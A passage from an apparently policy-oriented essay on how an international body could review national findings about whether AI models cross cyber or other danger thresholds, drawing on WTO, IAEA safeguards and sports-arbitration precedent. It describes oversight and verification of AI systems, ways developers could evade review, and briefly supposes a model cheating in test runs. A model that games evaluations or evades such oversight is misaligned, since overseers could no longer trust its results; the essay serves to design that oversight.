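| Three-year review | 36 months | 10 | 1,024 times |

The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on trade in genetically modified organisms, gives a government 270 days to decide on an import, and the government can extend that period by asking for more information. The WTO's biotech panel began work in March 2004 and published its final report in September 2006. Wüger (2006) notes in *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* that the usual period for a panel is six months.

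The estimate depends on the period it covers. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 130.8 days. At that rate, time horizons would double 2.8 times during a one-year review, growing about sevenfold, and 8.4 times during a three-year review, growing about 330-fold.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be biased if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, but the available data didn't allow a test of this.

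Some doublings of an AI system's time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The difficulty of doubling is uneven between about 2 and 30 minutes, and today's best models are far past that range. The finding therefore affects comparisons with early models more than counts of future doublings.

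Three years is still too far to extrapolate. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks, and three years of growth would multiply that by 1,024, to about 14 years of full-time work. Nobody knows how to test a model on tasks that long. Software tasks are also more relevant to the cyber threshold than to the nerve-agent one, and models' ability to help with chemistry may improve at a different rate.

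The model under review doesn't improve by itself, though outsiders may build better tools around it. The larger problem with delay is that other models overtake it. After a year, halting the model may protect nobody if its successors are on sale, and a finding that it did not cross a threshold is little evidence about whether they do. A review lasting a month or two can still affect the model people are using.

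### Halt or continue in the meantime

A restriction challenged at the WTO normally stays in force during the dispute, so delay helps the government that imposed it, as it did in the thirteen-year dispute over beef. If an AI developer must halt by default while a dispute is pending, its competitors and their governments will gain from every extra week.

The EC had a general moratorium on approving new genetically modified crops from October 1998 to August 2003, the period covered by the complaints according to ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, though it never formally adopted one. According to InforMEA, a UN-backed portal on environmental treaties, approvals stopped through the acts and omissions of five member states, the European Commission or both. The panel treated the moratorium as a decision to delay and not as a health measure, so the EC didn't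 have to justify it scientifically. But SPS rules also forbid undue delay in approval procedures. According to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the panel found that the EC had broken this rule through the moratorium itself and for 24 of the 27 products at issue. An AI treaty that halts models during review would need a similar rule, because opponents of a model could otherwise ban it by never finishing the review.

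If release continues during review, the developer gains from delay because it earns money from the model every day. It can also slow the review because it controls access. Howse and Horn describe a similar problem with biotech companies, which held much of the information needed to judge the risks and had an interest in playing them down. The WTO panel could not summon them as witnesses. Under a halt, a developer that withholds information loses sales. This seems the best argument for making a halt the default, because the developer can usually do more than anyone else to resolve the doubt.

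How long it is worth delaying a release also depends on whether the release can be undone. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model crossed the threshold, and that withholding the weights of a model that did not cross it does 1 unit of harm a month. The expected harm from withholding is then 0.9 units a month. If publishing the weights of a model that did cross would do 90 units of permanent harm, the expected harm from publication is 9 units. Withholding the weights is therefore worthwhile for up to ten months, provided the review then reaches the right answer.

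If a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can stop most of the harm by cutting off access. If there is a 10% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, and a model that had crossed would do 6 units of harm a month while it was available, the expected harm is 0.6 units a month. That is less than the monthly loss from a halt, so continuing is better however long the review takes. At 12 units a month, the expected harm is 1.2 units, which is more than the loss from a halt, so halting is better.

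These numbers are invented, but they suggest different defaults for different releases. A developer should hold back weights during a review. It could keep offering a hosted model under close monitoring if the doubt concerned attacks on small company networks. If the doubt concerned nerve agents, even a hosted model should wait, because a few weeks of access might be enough to cause many deaths.

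The hold on publication should begin when the developer submits the model for testing. If it began only when an institute reported doubts, a developer that expected a bad report could publish the weights the day before. A developer that skips testing shouldn't be free to publish sooner than one that submits its model.

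## Checking the facts directly instead of reviewing reasons

WTO panels and the Strasbourg court mostly review other people's measurements. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks whether states are diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, take their own. They also use each state's figures, following detailed rules on how much to rely on them.

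### How nuclear safeguards divide the work

States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept inspections under an agreement with the IAEA. These agreements follow a standard IAEA text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153.

Each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships out 45 kg. It should then hold 105 kg. If a count finds 103.5 kg, 1.5 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, but if the measurements are accurate only to within 2 kg, there may be no loss. The agency therefore has to state how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is.

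Under paragraph 7, the agency verifies the "findings of the State's system", partly through "independent measurements and observations". It must also take "due account of the technical effectiveness of the State's system". Inspectors can watch plant staff take samples, obtain duplicates, and have the agency's own standard samples analysed to check the measurements. They may not operate the plant, so they ask the staff to carry out any operation they want to see.

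A good national system gets lighter inspections. Paragraph 81 lists the criteria, which have rough counterparts for AI.

| What makes inspections heavier or lighter | Rough counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| The material's form, composition, enrichment and accessibility | How dangerous the ability is, and whether the weights are public |
| How effective the state's system is, including whether plant operators are independent of it, how promptly it reports and how well its figures match the agency's | Whether the institute is independent of the developer, reports on time and has done well in earlier retests |
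| The number, type and design of the state's nuclear facilities | How many developers and models the institute covers |
| How far the state's nuclear activities are tied to other states | Whether institutes abroad have tested the same models |
| New techniques, such as better statistical sampling | Better elicitation, or better tools for reading transcripts |

Routine inspections also have a yearly limit. For a large plutonium plant, the limit in person-days is 30 times the square root of its stock or annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is greater. Four times as much plutonium therefore only doubles the limit.

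In the mid-1970s, the IAEA's *Systems of Accounting for and Control of Nuclear Material* explained the limits of this trust. The agency's responsibility for detecting diversion "cannot be transferred" to the state. But if a state continuously verified its plants' accounts, the agency could accept a less sensitive target for its own checks, which then had to detect only larger losses. If the state's work got worse, the agency could return to heavier checking.

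The agency defers by checking less, but it still reaches its own conclusion. Lighter checking means that a larger loss can go unnoticed. An AI body could similarly rerun a twentieth of the tests from an institute with a good record and half of those from a new one. The new institute would build its record through these checks.

### Iraq and North Korea

For about 20 years, the agency concentrated on states' declared material at their declared plants. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a weapons programme that Iraq had not declared. The Federation of American Scientists describes how Iraq buried most of the equipment for one method of enriching uranium, then dug it up and moved it between sites by convoy. Inspectors traced the equipment to military camps, where Iraqi personnel stopped them at the front gate and fired warning shots. The inspectors photographed a convoy trying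 to leave by the back.

More careful checks of the declared material would not have found this equipment. Similarly, if a developer submits one model and keeps a stronger one for internal use, an AI institute could correctly find that the submitted model crosses no threshold without learning whether the stronger one does, however good its tests are.

The agency's own measurements exposed a false declaration by North Korea. When the country declared its nuclear material in May 1992, a month after its agreement took effect, it said it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel in a single campaign, in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste from the process. Fuel changes composition in a reactor, so plutonium and waste from one campaign should both fit the history of the same fuel.

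According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), inconsistencies emerged in July 1992 between North Korea's plutonium and the declared history of its fuel, and between the plutonium and the waste. The agency could not rule out that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared, whether grams or kilograms. A reviewer who had only the declaration could hardly have discovered these inconsistencies.

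The agency then asked to visit two sites it believed were related to nuclear waste. North Korea refused, because it said the sites were military and because the agency had used information from a third party. The Director General, Hans Blix, replied that military status did not exempt a site if the agency had reason to think it relevant. He offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets, provided inspectors could still take samples.

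On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, formally requested access to two sites in North Korea. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the agency's Board found the country in non-compliance, found separately that the agency was "not able to verify" that no material had gone to weapons, and referred the case to the UN Security Council.

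The samples revealed the problem within about three months, but the agency couldn't force North Korea to give it access to the two sites. Nearly nine months passed between the first inconsistencies and the Board's finding. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

After Iraq, the agency's Board confirmed that safeguards agreements already let inspectors check whether a declaration was complete as well as correct. But inspectors had few tools for checking completeness, and North Korea had refused the main one, the special inspection. In 1997 the Board approved a model for an Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its agreement. The protocol routinely gives inspectors more information and access to more places, so a visit is less of an accusation.

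In 2019 and 2020, inspectors used this kind of access, called complementary access, at three undeclared locations in Iran and found man-made uranium particles at each. When the IAEA's Director General told the Board about these findings in 2025, he was still seeking explanations for the particles. Better access had helped inspectors find evidence, but it couldn't compel Iran to explain it. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) responded to the Board's request for a full assessment, including whether the agency could verify that Iran had not diverted material.

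The IAEA limits its conclusions to what its access can support. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force. For 75 of them, it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it had not finished looking for undeclared material and activities. It does not draw the broader conclusion for any state without a protocol.

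An AI body could make the same distinction. If it has access to a particular model, it can conclude that the model did not cross a threshold. To conclude that none of a developer's models has crossed it, the body needs a right to look for other models.

Physical inspection would help with that search. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as data centre inspections, can often replace them. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, finds limited clarity about how to combine methods so that they cover each other's weaknesses instead of adding new ones. An inspector might also find an undeclared model in a data centre without learning what it can do.

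### Five forms of access

An international body's access to a tested model can range from the institute's report to the model itself. Each form of access helps the body check some of the four layers of a finding (the measurement, the inference from it to real danger, the interpretation of the threshold and the judgement of how much risk is tolerable) and exposes different secrets.

| Access | What the body can check | What it exposes |
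|---|---|---|
| The report alone | The reading of the threshold and the tolerance for risk, if the institute explains them | Only what the institute chose to disclose |
| Raw logs and transcripts | Most of the measurement, and some of the inference | Test tasks, elicitation methods and any dangerous answers |
| Supervised reruns | The measurement, including whether the setup works | The same, plus how the institute runs its tests |
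| The body's own tests through an interface | The measurement and much of the elicitation, and the inference if the body designs a more realistic task | What the model can do, and perhaps the body's test tasks to the developer |
| Full model access | All of the measurement, including the effect of further training, and more of the inference | Potentially the weights and the developer's training methods |

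The body doesn't need to read every log, but it must choose for itself which ones to read. Suppose an institute made 300 runs and someone altered ten of the transcripts. If the body reads 60 at random, it has a 90% chance of seeing at least one of the ten, though it would still have to recognise the alteration.

Supervised reruns are closest to nuclear practice, since the institute's staff do the work while inspectors watch. The body could also bring its own standard sample, a model it knows has a hidden ability. The nuclear agency is allowed to make some routine inspections without notice, and an AI body should have the same right, because surprise makes it harder to substitute a weaker model.

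When the body tests through an interface, it can try its own ideas. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4, including open-ended work in which teams apply their own methods. For GPT-5, outside assessments covered hacking and planning laboratory work. But the body can't confirm through an interface alone which model is answering. To settle that, the developer could compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the weights file, in front of an inspector, who could later check that the released model has the same hash.

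Full access matters most if the threshold covers what a thief could do with the weights, because a thief can train the model further. It is also the most dangerous form of access, since nobody can recall a stolen copy. INFCIRC/153 suggests a way to reduce the risk. A state can ask the agency to examine particularly sensitive design information on the state's premises, so the documents never leave. The state can also reject individual inspectors, though the Board may act if repeated rejections obstruct inspections. Under similar rules, AI inspectors could work where the weights are stored and take away only their results.

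### What developers already allow

Some outside evaluators already have much of this access. In 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models. For that review, METR received the internal evidence behind Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's autonomy thresholds. An international body would need much the same material to review a finding that a model had not crossed a threshold. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that its assessment depended on, but it could not publish the answers.

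Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to the raw record of the models' reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. An international body could attach a similar statement to each decision, so that governments would know whether the decision depended on information they couldn't see.

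In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating AI research. Anthropic still had to update the public version of its report, so METR promised to publish another review if the changes materially affected its opinion. This guards against a company publishing something different from what the reviewer approved.

Evaluators got more access in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". The team's six members use company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. It cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

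OpenAI's terms seem narrower. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. It also set out protocols for a secure workspace on OpenAI's premises, for disputes, and for disclosure periods before publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that.

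Given these arrangements, a developer can hardly argue that letting outsiders examine a frontier model would ruin its business. The arrangements are weaker evidence that states would accept international inspectors, because the companies agreed to these evaluators and no treaty obliges them to continue. A government that doesn't mind METR in Anthropic's offices may object strongly to an inspector from a rival state. For example, the US government asked companies to keep new models even from AISI until US authorities had tested them.

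### Burden of proof and refused access

Under INFCIRC/153, a state must declare its nuclear material and let inspectors verify it. If the Board finds that the agency can't verify that no material has been diverted to a bomb, it may report this to the Security Council without proof of diversion. Before doing so, the Board must consider how much assurance the existing checks provide and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The state can take most disputes under the agreement to arbitration, but not this finding.

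In AI reviews, the burden should fall on whoever controls the evidence. The institute should therefore produce the transcripts behind a finding that a model crossed the capability threshold, or the elicitation record behind a finding that it did not. When a foreign critic claims that a better method would have elicited the capability, it is fair to ask for a demonstration only if the critic can get access to the model.

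When a state refuses access, the body can report that it was unable to verify the finding, and a provisional halt can rest on that alone. It doesn't need to guess why the state refused. Whether the refusal also makes a crossing more likely depends on how often states with nothing to hide would refuse too:

odds of a crossing after refusal = odds before × (refusal rate for models that crossed ÷ refusal rate for models that did not)

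In the earlier case, a good institute's clean report left an 8.3% probability of a crossing. Suppose states refuse access to 60% of the models that have crossed. If they also refuse access to 30% of those that have not, in order to protect secrets, a refusal raises the probability to 15%. If they refuse access to only 5% of those that have not, a refusal raises it to 52%. These rates are invented, but they suggest that the body should protect secrets well, because states then have fewer innocent reasons to refuse and a refusal is stronger evidence of a crossing.

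Iraq shows the danger of inferring too much from concealment. It had obstructed inspectors for years, and by 2003 the American and British governments treated that record as evidence of continuing weapons programmes. IAEA inspectors looked for signs that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme and found none, and it turned out that Iraq had not revived it.

A short delay for a stated reason should also count for less than an open-ended refusal. If the developer would give access but its government forbids it, the refusal may reflect general policy more than anything about the model. The body still can't verify the finding, so the provisional halt should apply either way.

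### Weighing plutonium and testing ability

The strongest objection to using nuclear safeguards as a model for AI is that inspectors can't weigh an ability as they can plutonium. A plant holds a definite amount of plutonium however hard anyone looks, and two competent laboratories should agree on it within known limits. The agency also had rough figures for how much a bomb requires, up to 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235. A model's measured success rate, however, depends on the testers' prompts and tools. Removing plutonium should also leave a gap in the accounts, whereas someone can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place.

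The objection is right about accounting, but the hard part in Iraq was finding out whether anything existed outside the accounts, which could not be done by weighing material. The IAEA has to search for signs of undeclared activity and judge whether it has searched enough, a problem much like elicitation. Blix accepted that no safeguards system could give absolute assurance. States still thought the agency's qualified conclusions were worth having, and by June 2025 the Additional Protocol was in force in 144 of them, according to the IAEA.

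Some parts of a capability finding are also easy to verify. Inspectors can establish which weights file the institute tested, how many runs it made and whether the tools worked. If they watch a model break into the test network, they have evidence about as strong as the North Korean samples.

The objection is much stronger against a finding that a model has not crossed a threshold, because even with full access, better testers might have succeeded where the inspectors failed. The body should therefore report an upper bound on the success rate and the setup it applies to, much as the agency reports limits of accuracy. Its own team should spend most of its time on methods that the institute didn't try.

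## A worked review, from finding to decision

Suppose states have agreed that a model crosses a cyber threshold if it succeeds in at least 20% of its attempts on a set of expert hacking tasks. A developer may not release a model that has crossed the threshold. The task set is closed, meaning only the institutes see the tasks, so developers can't train their models on them. Each run is one attempt at a task that the testers pick at random.

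The shared tasks avoid a problem that Anterola, Ball and colleagues describe in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). Companies often rely on internal tests for their own thresholds, so outsiders can't easily verify whether a model has crossed one. Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum threshold and a shared procedure for measuring it. The states in this case have agreed on the tasks and the number but left elicitation to each institute.

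The developer's home state has an independent institute with a good record. The institute runs the new model ten times on one prompt and stops each run after two hours. All ten fail. The institute sends the international body a three-page report, finding that the model has not crossed the threshold, and the developer prepares to publish the weights.

### What is wrong with the finding

After ten failures, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 25.9%. That is above 20%, so the runs do not support the finding. The bound is still above 20% at 90% confidence, at 20.6%, if the institute objects that 95% is an arbitrary standard.

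An honest institute could easily miss this. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formula for error bars is unreliable on small samples. When a model fails every time, the formula gives an error bar of zero width, so the institute would report a 0% success rate with no uncertainty.

The two-hour limit is a worse fault, and no formula would reveal it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's median successful run on AISI's hardest cyber range took 15.4 hours. Its fastest took more than five, so AISI would have scored it zero under a two-hour limit.

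### Choosing among four decisions

The body could uphold the finding, substitute its own, remand it or impose a provisional halt. Upholding it would take the least work, but the body would be vouching for a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support.

To replace a national finding with its own, the body would need access to the model and the closed tasks, skilled testers, and the legal authority to overrule a state. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) has that kind of authority. Its *Procedural Rules* give an appeal panel "full power to review the facts and the law". The panel can replace a decision, or annul it and refer the case back. It can also order the production of documents and appoint its own experts.

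Doping cases resemble capability findings because a national body may have to rule on its own country's athletes. Under New Zealand's rules, set out in the Sport Integrity Commission's *Results Management*, the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) must not defer to the decision under appeal. The rules also allow appeals against a finding of no violation. In other cases, CAS may exceptionally exercise restraint if the first decision-maker has better technical expertise, according to a summary by Football Legal.

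The New Zealand rules also let the World Anti-Doping Agency appeal if a tribunal misses a reasonable deadline for its decision, as if the tribunal had found no violation. An AI treaty could likewise treat an institute's silence as a finding that no threshold was crossed, for the purpose of review only, so that a state could not avoid review by keeping quiet.

The body has no basis here for a finding of its own, because ten failures under a short time limit don't show whether the model crossed the threshold. A body without the power to remand could not settle the question. WTO appeals have no remand, so the Appellate Body completes a panel's analysis itself where it can, as Yanovich and Voon (2006) explain in *Completing the Analysis in WTO Appeals*. In a dispute over American farm subsidies, it could not do so for pig meat and poultry, and *United States Subsidies on Upland Cotton* records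 that those claims ended without a finding of a breach.

A remand is suitable when the body believes the institute is honest. In an English case, a judge accepted the integrity of a specialist tribunal that had given inadequate reasons, but did not send the matter back. According to Litigation Letter's *Power to remit*, the Court of Appeal held that not sending it back was disproportionate, because the tribunal could have supplied better reasons. The body needs enough expertise to write precise instructions, and some way to respond if the institute ignores them.

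The international body also has to decide whether the finding stays in force while it is being reconsidered. American courts normally cancel a faulty agency decision, but they sometimes send it back and leave it standing. ACUS's *Remand Without Vacatur* (2013), a recommendation from the federal agency that advises on administrative procedure, counts more than seventy such rulings by one appeals court. In *Matson Navigation Company, Inc. v. Department of Transportation* (2020), a federal court in Washington weighed how serious the faults were against the disruption that cancelling the decision would cause.

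The faults are serious, and suspending the finding would delay the developer by only a few weeks, whereas nobody can recall published weights. The body therefore sends the finding back to the institute and imposes a provisional halt while the institute repeats the test. When it imposes the halt, the body must name the missing evidence, set deadlines and keep to them itself.

### The instructions

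The body asks for stronger elicitation, 30 runs, the logs and an outside observer. "Stronger elicitation" is too vague to check, so the instructions list steps. The institute must remove the two-hour limit, train away the model's refusals, and try at least four combinations of prompts and tools on practice tasks outside the closed set. It then uses the best combination for all 30 runs.

Fourteen failures in 14 runs would be enough to bring the upper bound below 20%, but a single success would push it back above. A model with a true success rate of 5%, well under the threshold, would fail all 14 runs only 49% of the time. With 30 runs, the upper bound stays below 20% as long as there are no more than two successes, which would happen 81% of the time with the same model.

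| Successes in 30 runs | What the runs support, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | No crossing (upper bounds of 9.5%, 14.9% and 19.5%) |
| 3 to 10 | Neither finding |
| 11 or more | A crossing |

The institute must commit to 30 runs before it starts. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, uses the same bound and states that it requires a fixed sample size and independent trials. If the institute could stop when the first 14 runs all failed, or otherwise go on to 30 runs and accept up to two successes, it would clear a model exactly at the threshold in 7.3% of reviews, instead of less than 5%. Three attempts at each of ten tasks would also be weaker evidence than 30 independent runs, because a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again.

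The body can use the logs to check that every failure was real. The observer, from another country's institute, watches the runs and tries the same setup on an older model that already solves some of the tasks. Without that comparison, 30 failures might only mean that the setup is broken. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on AISI's range are informative partly because two other models solved the same network.

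Thirty runs would cost only about $5,000, based on the median of $168 that Constantin reports for a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run. The institute could finish them in about two days by doing ten at a time, though failed runs could last longer.

### No success in 30 runs

In the first ending, the model fails all 30 runs. The upper bound on its success rate is 9.5%, less than half the threshold. The logs show no crashes, and the older model solved some of its tasks with the same setup. The body upholds the finding and lifts the halt.

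A critic could still say that a fifth combination of prompts and tools might have worked, and the bound can't rule that out. The body defers to the institute's judgment that it searched hard enough, partly because the institute knows the model well and has a good record. It would reopen the finding only if someone produced a transcript showing a better method working.

### Four successes in 30 runs

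In the second ending, the model succeeds four times, a rate of 13.3%. The exact interval, known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, comes from two equations:

P(4 or fewer successes in 30 runs) = 0.025, so p = 30.7%

P(4 or more successes in 30 runs) = 0.025, so p = 3.8%

The interval from 3.8% to 30.7% contains the threshold. The one-sided upper bound, which is the right comparison for the earlier figures, is 28.0%. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide in practice and prefer the Wilson interval, which runs from 5.3% to 29.7% here. The choice of method does not change the result.

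A model exactly at the 20% threshold would succeed four times or fewer in about a quarter of tests like this one, so the home state will not settle the question when it points out that 13.3% is below 20%. The state might also want to add the first ten failures, making four successes in 40. The upper bound would still be 21.4%, above the threshold, and the total would mix results from a good setup with results from a bad one.

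The four successes prove that the model can do some of the tasks, but the data don't show whether it does them often enough to cross the threshold, so either decision could be wrong. Letting the developer release the model puts the risk of error on the people the model could harm, while continuing the halt puts it on the developer.

Whether the halt continues can depend on the states' cut-off probability. Bowyer and colleagues describe a Bayesian method that treats every success rate as equally likely before any runs. After four successes in 30 runs, it gives a 23% probability that the true rate is at least 20%. The halt therefore continues if the cut-off is 10%, but the developer may release the model if it is 50%.

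The same method gives 8.6% for the original ten failures, just under the lower cut-off. But that figure assumes the setup could have detected the ability, which the two-hour limit made doubtful. The four successes show that the setup works.

Suppose the states chose 10%. Uncertainty then counts against the developer, and the body orders 100 more runs with the same setup, at a cost of roughly $17,000. If 13 of them succeed, the probability falls below 3% and the body lifts the halt. If 20 succeed, the probability rises above a third and the halt continues.

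In the meantime, the body could limit the developer's losses by letting vetted customers use the hosted model under monitoring while the developer keeps the weights private. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a factor for the type of release, which is 1 for a public hosted model, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights. Their values are illustrative, but the order seems right.

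One developer has already acted cautiously on this kind of doubt voluntarily. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the "Critical" level in the company's own rules. It paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By December, AISI's results supported a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, so the caution was justified in this case.

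### Changing one fact at a time

In the main case, the body reviews the institute's data and reasoning but leaves the testing to the institute. Other facts would call for a different level of review.

**The institute is part of the ministry that funds the developer.** It is normal for an institute to be part of a ministry. AISI belongs to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which promised a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" centre in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Neither fact proves that their findings are biased. But if the ministry also funds the developer, the international body should stop relying on the institute's word that it tried hard.

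Review then moves up to a partial retest, in which a second institute does 15 of the 30 runs with its own prompts and tools. If every run fails, each institute's 15 failures give an upper bound of 18.1% on the success rate, which is low enough to support the finding by itself. The conflict of interest affects only how far the body trusts the choices behind this calculation.

**The state refuses to release the logs on security grounds.** The body can first offer to send a few specialists with security clearance to read them at the institute. If the state refuses that too, the body can't review the institute's reasoning, because it can't tell whether the model failed a test or the run crashed. It then has to run its own 30 tests or have another institute run them. If the model fails all 30, the finding can stand without the logs. If the state also refuses access to the model, the body reports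 that it could not verify the finding, and the halt continues.

The state might produce the logs later, once it sees it is losing. CAS panels may exclude evidence that a party could have produced before the original decision, which discourages this tactic. An AI body shouldn't copy that rule for evidence that a model is dangerous, since the people at risk did nothing to cause the delay.

**The institute finds that a foreign rival's model crosses the threshold.** Suppose it reports 12 successes in 30 runs. Weak elicitation is no longer a worry, so the body should read the transcripts of all 12 successes. If the model cheated in two of them, ten real successes remain and the runs no longer support a crossing. The body should also ask for results from the same test on the home state's own models.

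Governments use test results to promote their own industries. After CAISI reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", according to NIST. That report may well have been accurate, and it was about weakness, not danger. A finding that a rival's model is dangerous would be even more useful to a government, so there is good reason to read the transcripts.

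The EU already has a procedure for reviewing one country's restriction on an AI system. *Article 81* of the AI Act, available on the European Commission's website, lets another national authority object to the restriction, and the Commission then decides whether it is justified. The Commission normally has six months, or 60 days if the case concerns a prohibited use of AI. If it approves the restriction, every member state must take appropriate measures against the system. If it doesn't, the first state must withdraw the restriction.

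The article gives the Commission no option to send a weak case back for more evidence. It also applies only to measures an authority has taken, so it would not help a country that thought its neighbour had wrongly cleared a system.

### Writing the decision

Panels at the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) may announce a result before they give their reasons, and an award from an ordinary CAS arbitration is enforceable from the announcement. An AI body could do the same with a provisional halt, as long as the reasons followed within days. CAS doesn't recognise dissenting opinions, but an AI body should publish them, because a dissenting tester may have noticed a fault that the majority missed.

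A decision in the second ending might read as follows, with days counted from the start of the halt.

| Part | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Question | Does this version of the model, which we identify by the fingerprint of its weights file, succeed in at least 20% of attempts on the closed task set? We do not decide anything about the developer's other models. |
| Level of review, and why | We reviewed the institute's data and reasoning and ran no tests ourselves. The institute is independent and had full access. We looked closely because its first report did not support its finding and because nobody can recall published weights. |
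| Evidence seen | Logs of all 40 runs, transcripts of the four successes and of ten failures that we chose at random, the observer's report, and results for the older model. |
| Evidence not seen | The developer's internal tests, and any test against active defenders. |
| Result | The model succeeded in four of 30 runs, with a 95% interval of 3.8% to 30.7%. This supports neither finding. The developer may not publish the weights, but may offer the hosted model to vetted customers under monitoring. The institute and a second institute must finish 100 more runs by day 75. |
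| Next review | Day 90, or earlier if the developer changes the model or someone documents a better method. |

States will want to dispute the part on unseen evidence, because it shows what they withheld. Other governments can also use it to see what could still change the result.

The decision needs a review date even when the finding stands, because a developer can change a model without changing its name. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the cyber range The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and a newer version in six of ten. Two equally able versions would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the newer version also solved an industrial control range that no earlier model had solved, which is better evidence of improvement.

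### Signs that reviews are going wrong

Some faults in a body's reviews show up only over many decisions. If one finding in ten has a serious flaw, the chance that 40 in a row have none is about 1.5%, so a body that has upheld 40 in a row has probably missed something. To check whether it treats weaker states more harshly, the body could compare how often it retests equally complete reports from weaker and stronger states.

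It is easier to see when a finding comes late. The assessment of Kimi K3 came only days before the planned release of the weights, which Moonshot later published, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026 and published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. If an international body waited for such a report before starting its review, the review would come even later.

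| Fault | Signs |
|---|---|
| Approving every finding | The body has never remanded a finding, and its decisions repeat the institutes' summaries |
| Citing deference while retesting everything | Decisions praise the institute's record, but the body's own runs settle every case |
| Stricter review for weaker states | New institutes face retests for reports as complete as those the body accepts from AISI or CAISI |
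| Deciding after the model has been replaced | A successor is on sale, or the weights are public, before the decision appears |
| Reviewing only findings of crossing | The body has never reopened a clean report, and nobody has a right to challenge one |
| Remanding without end | Each remand adds demands that the body could have made the first time |
| Choosing which runs to count | The logs contain more runs than the report, or the institute chose the number of runs after seeing results |
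| Treating missing evidence as reassurance | The decision has no list of what the body did not see |
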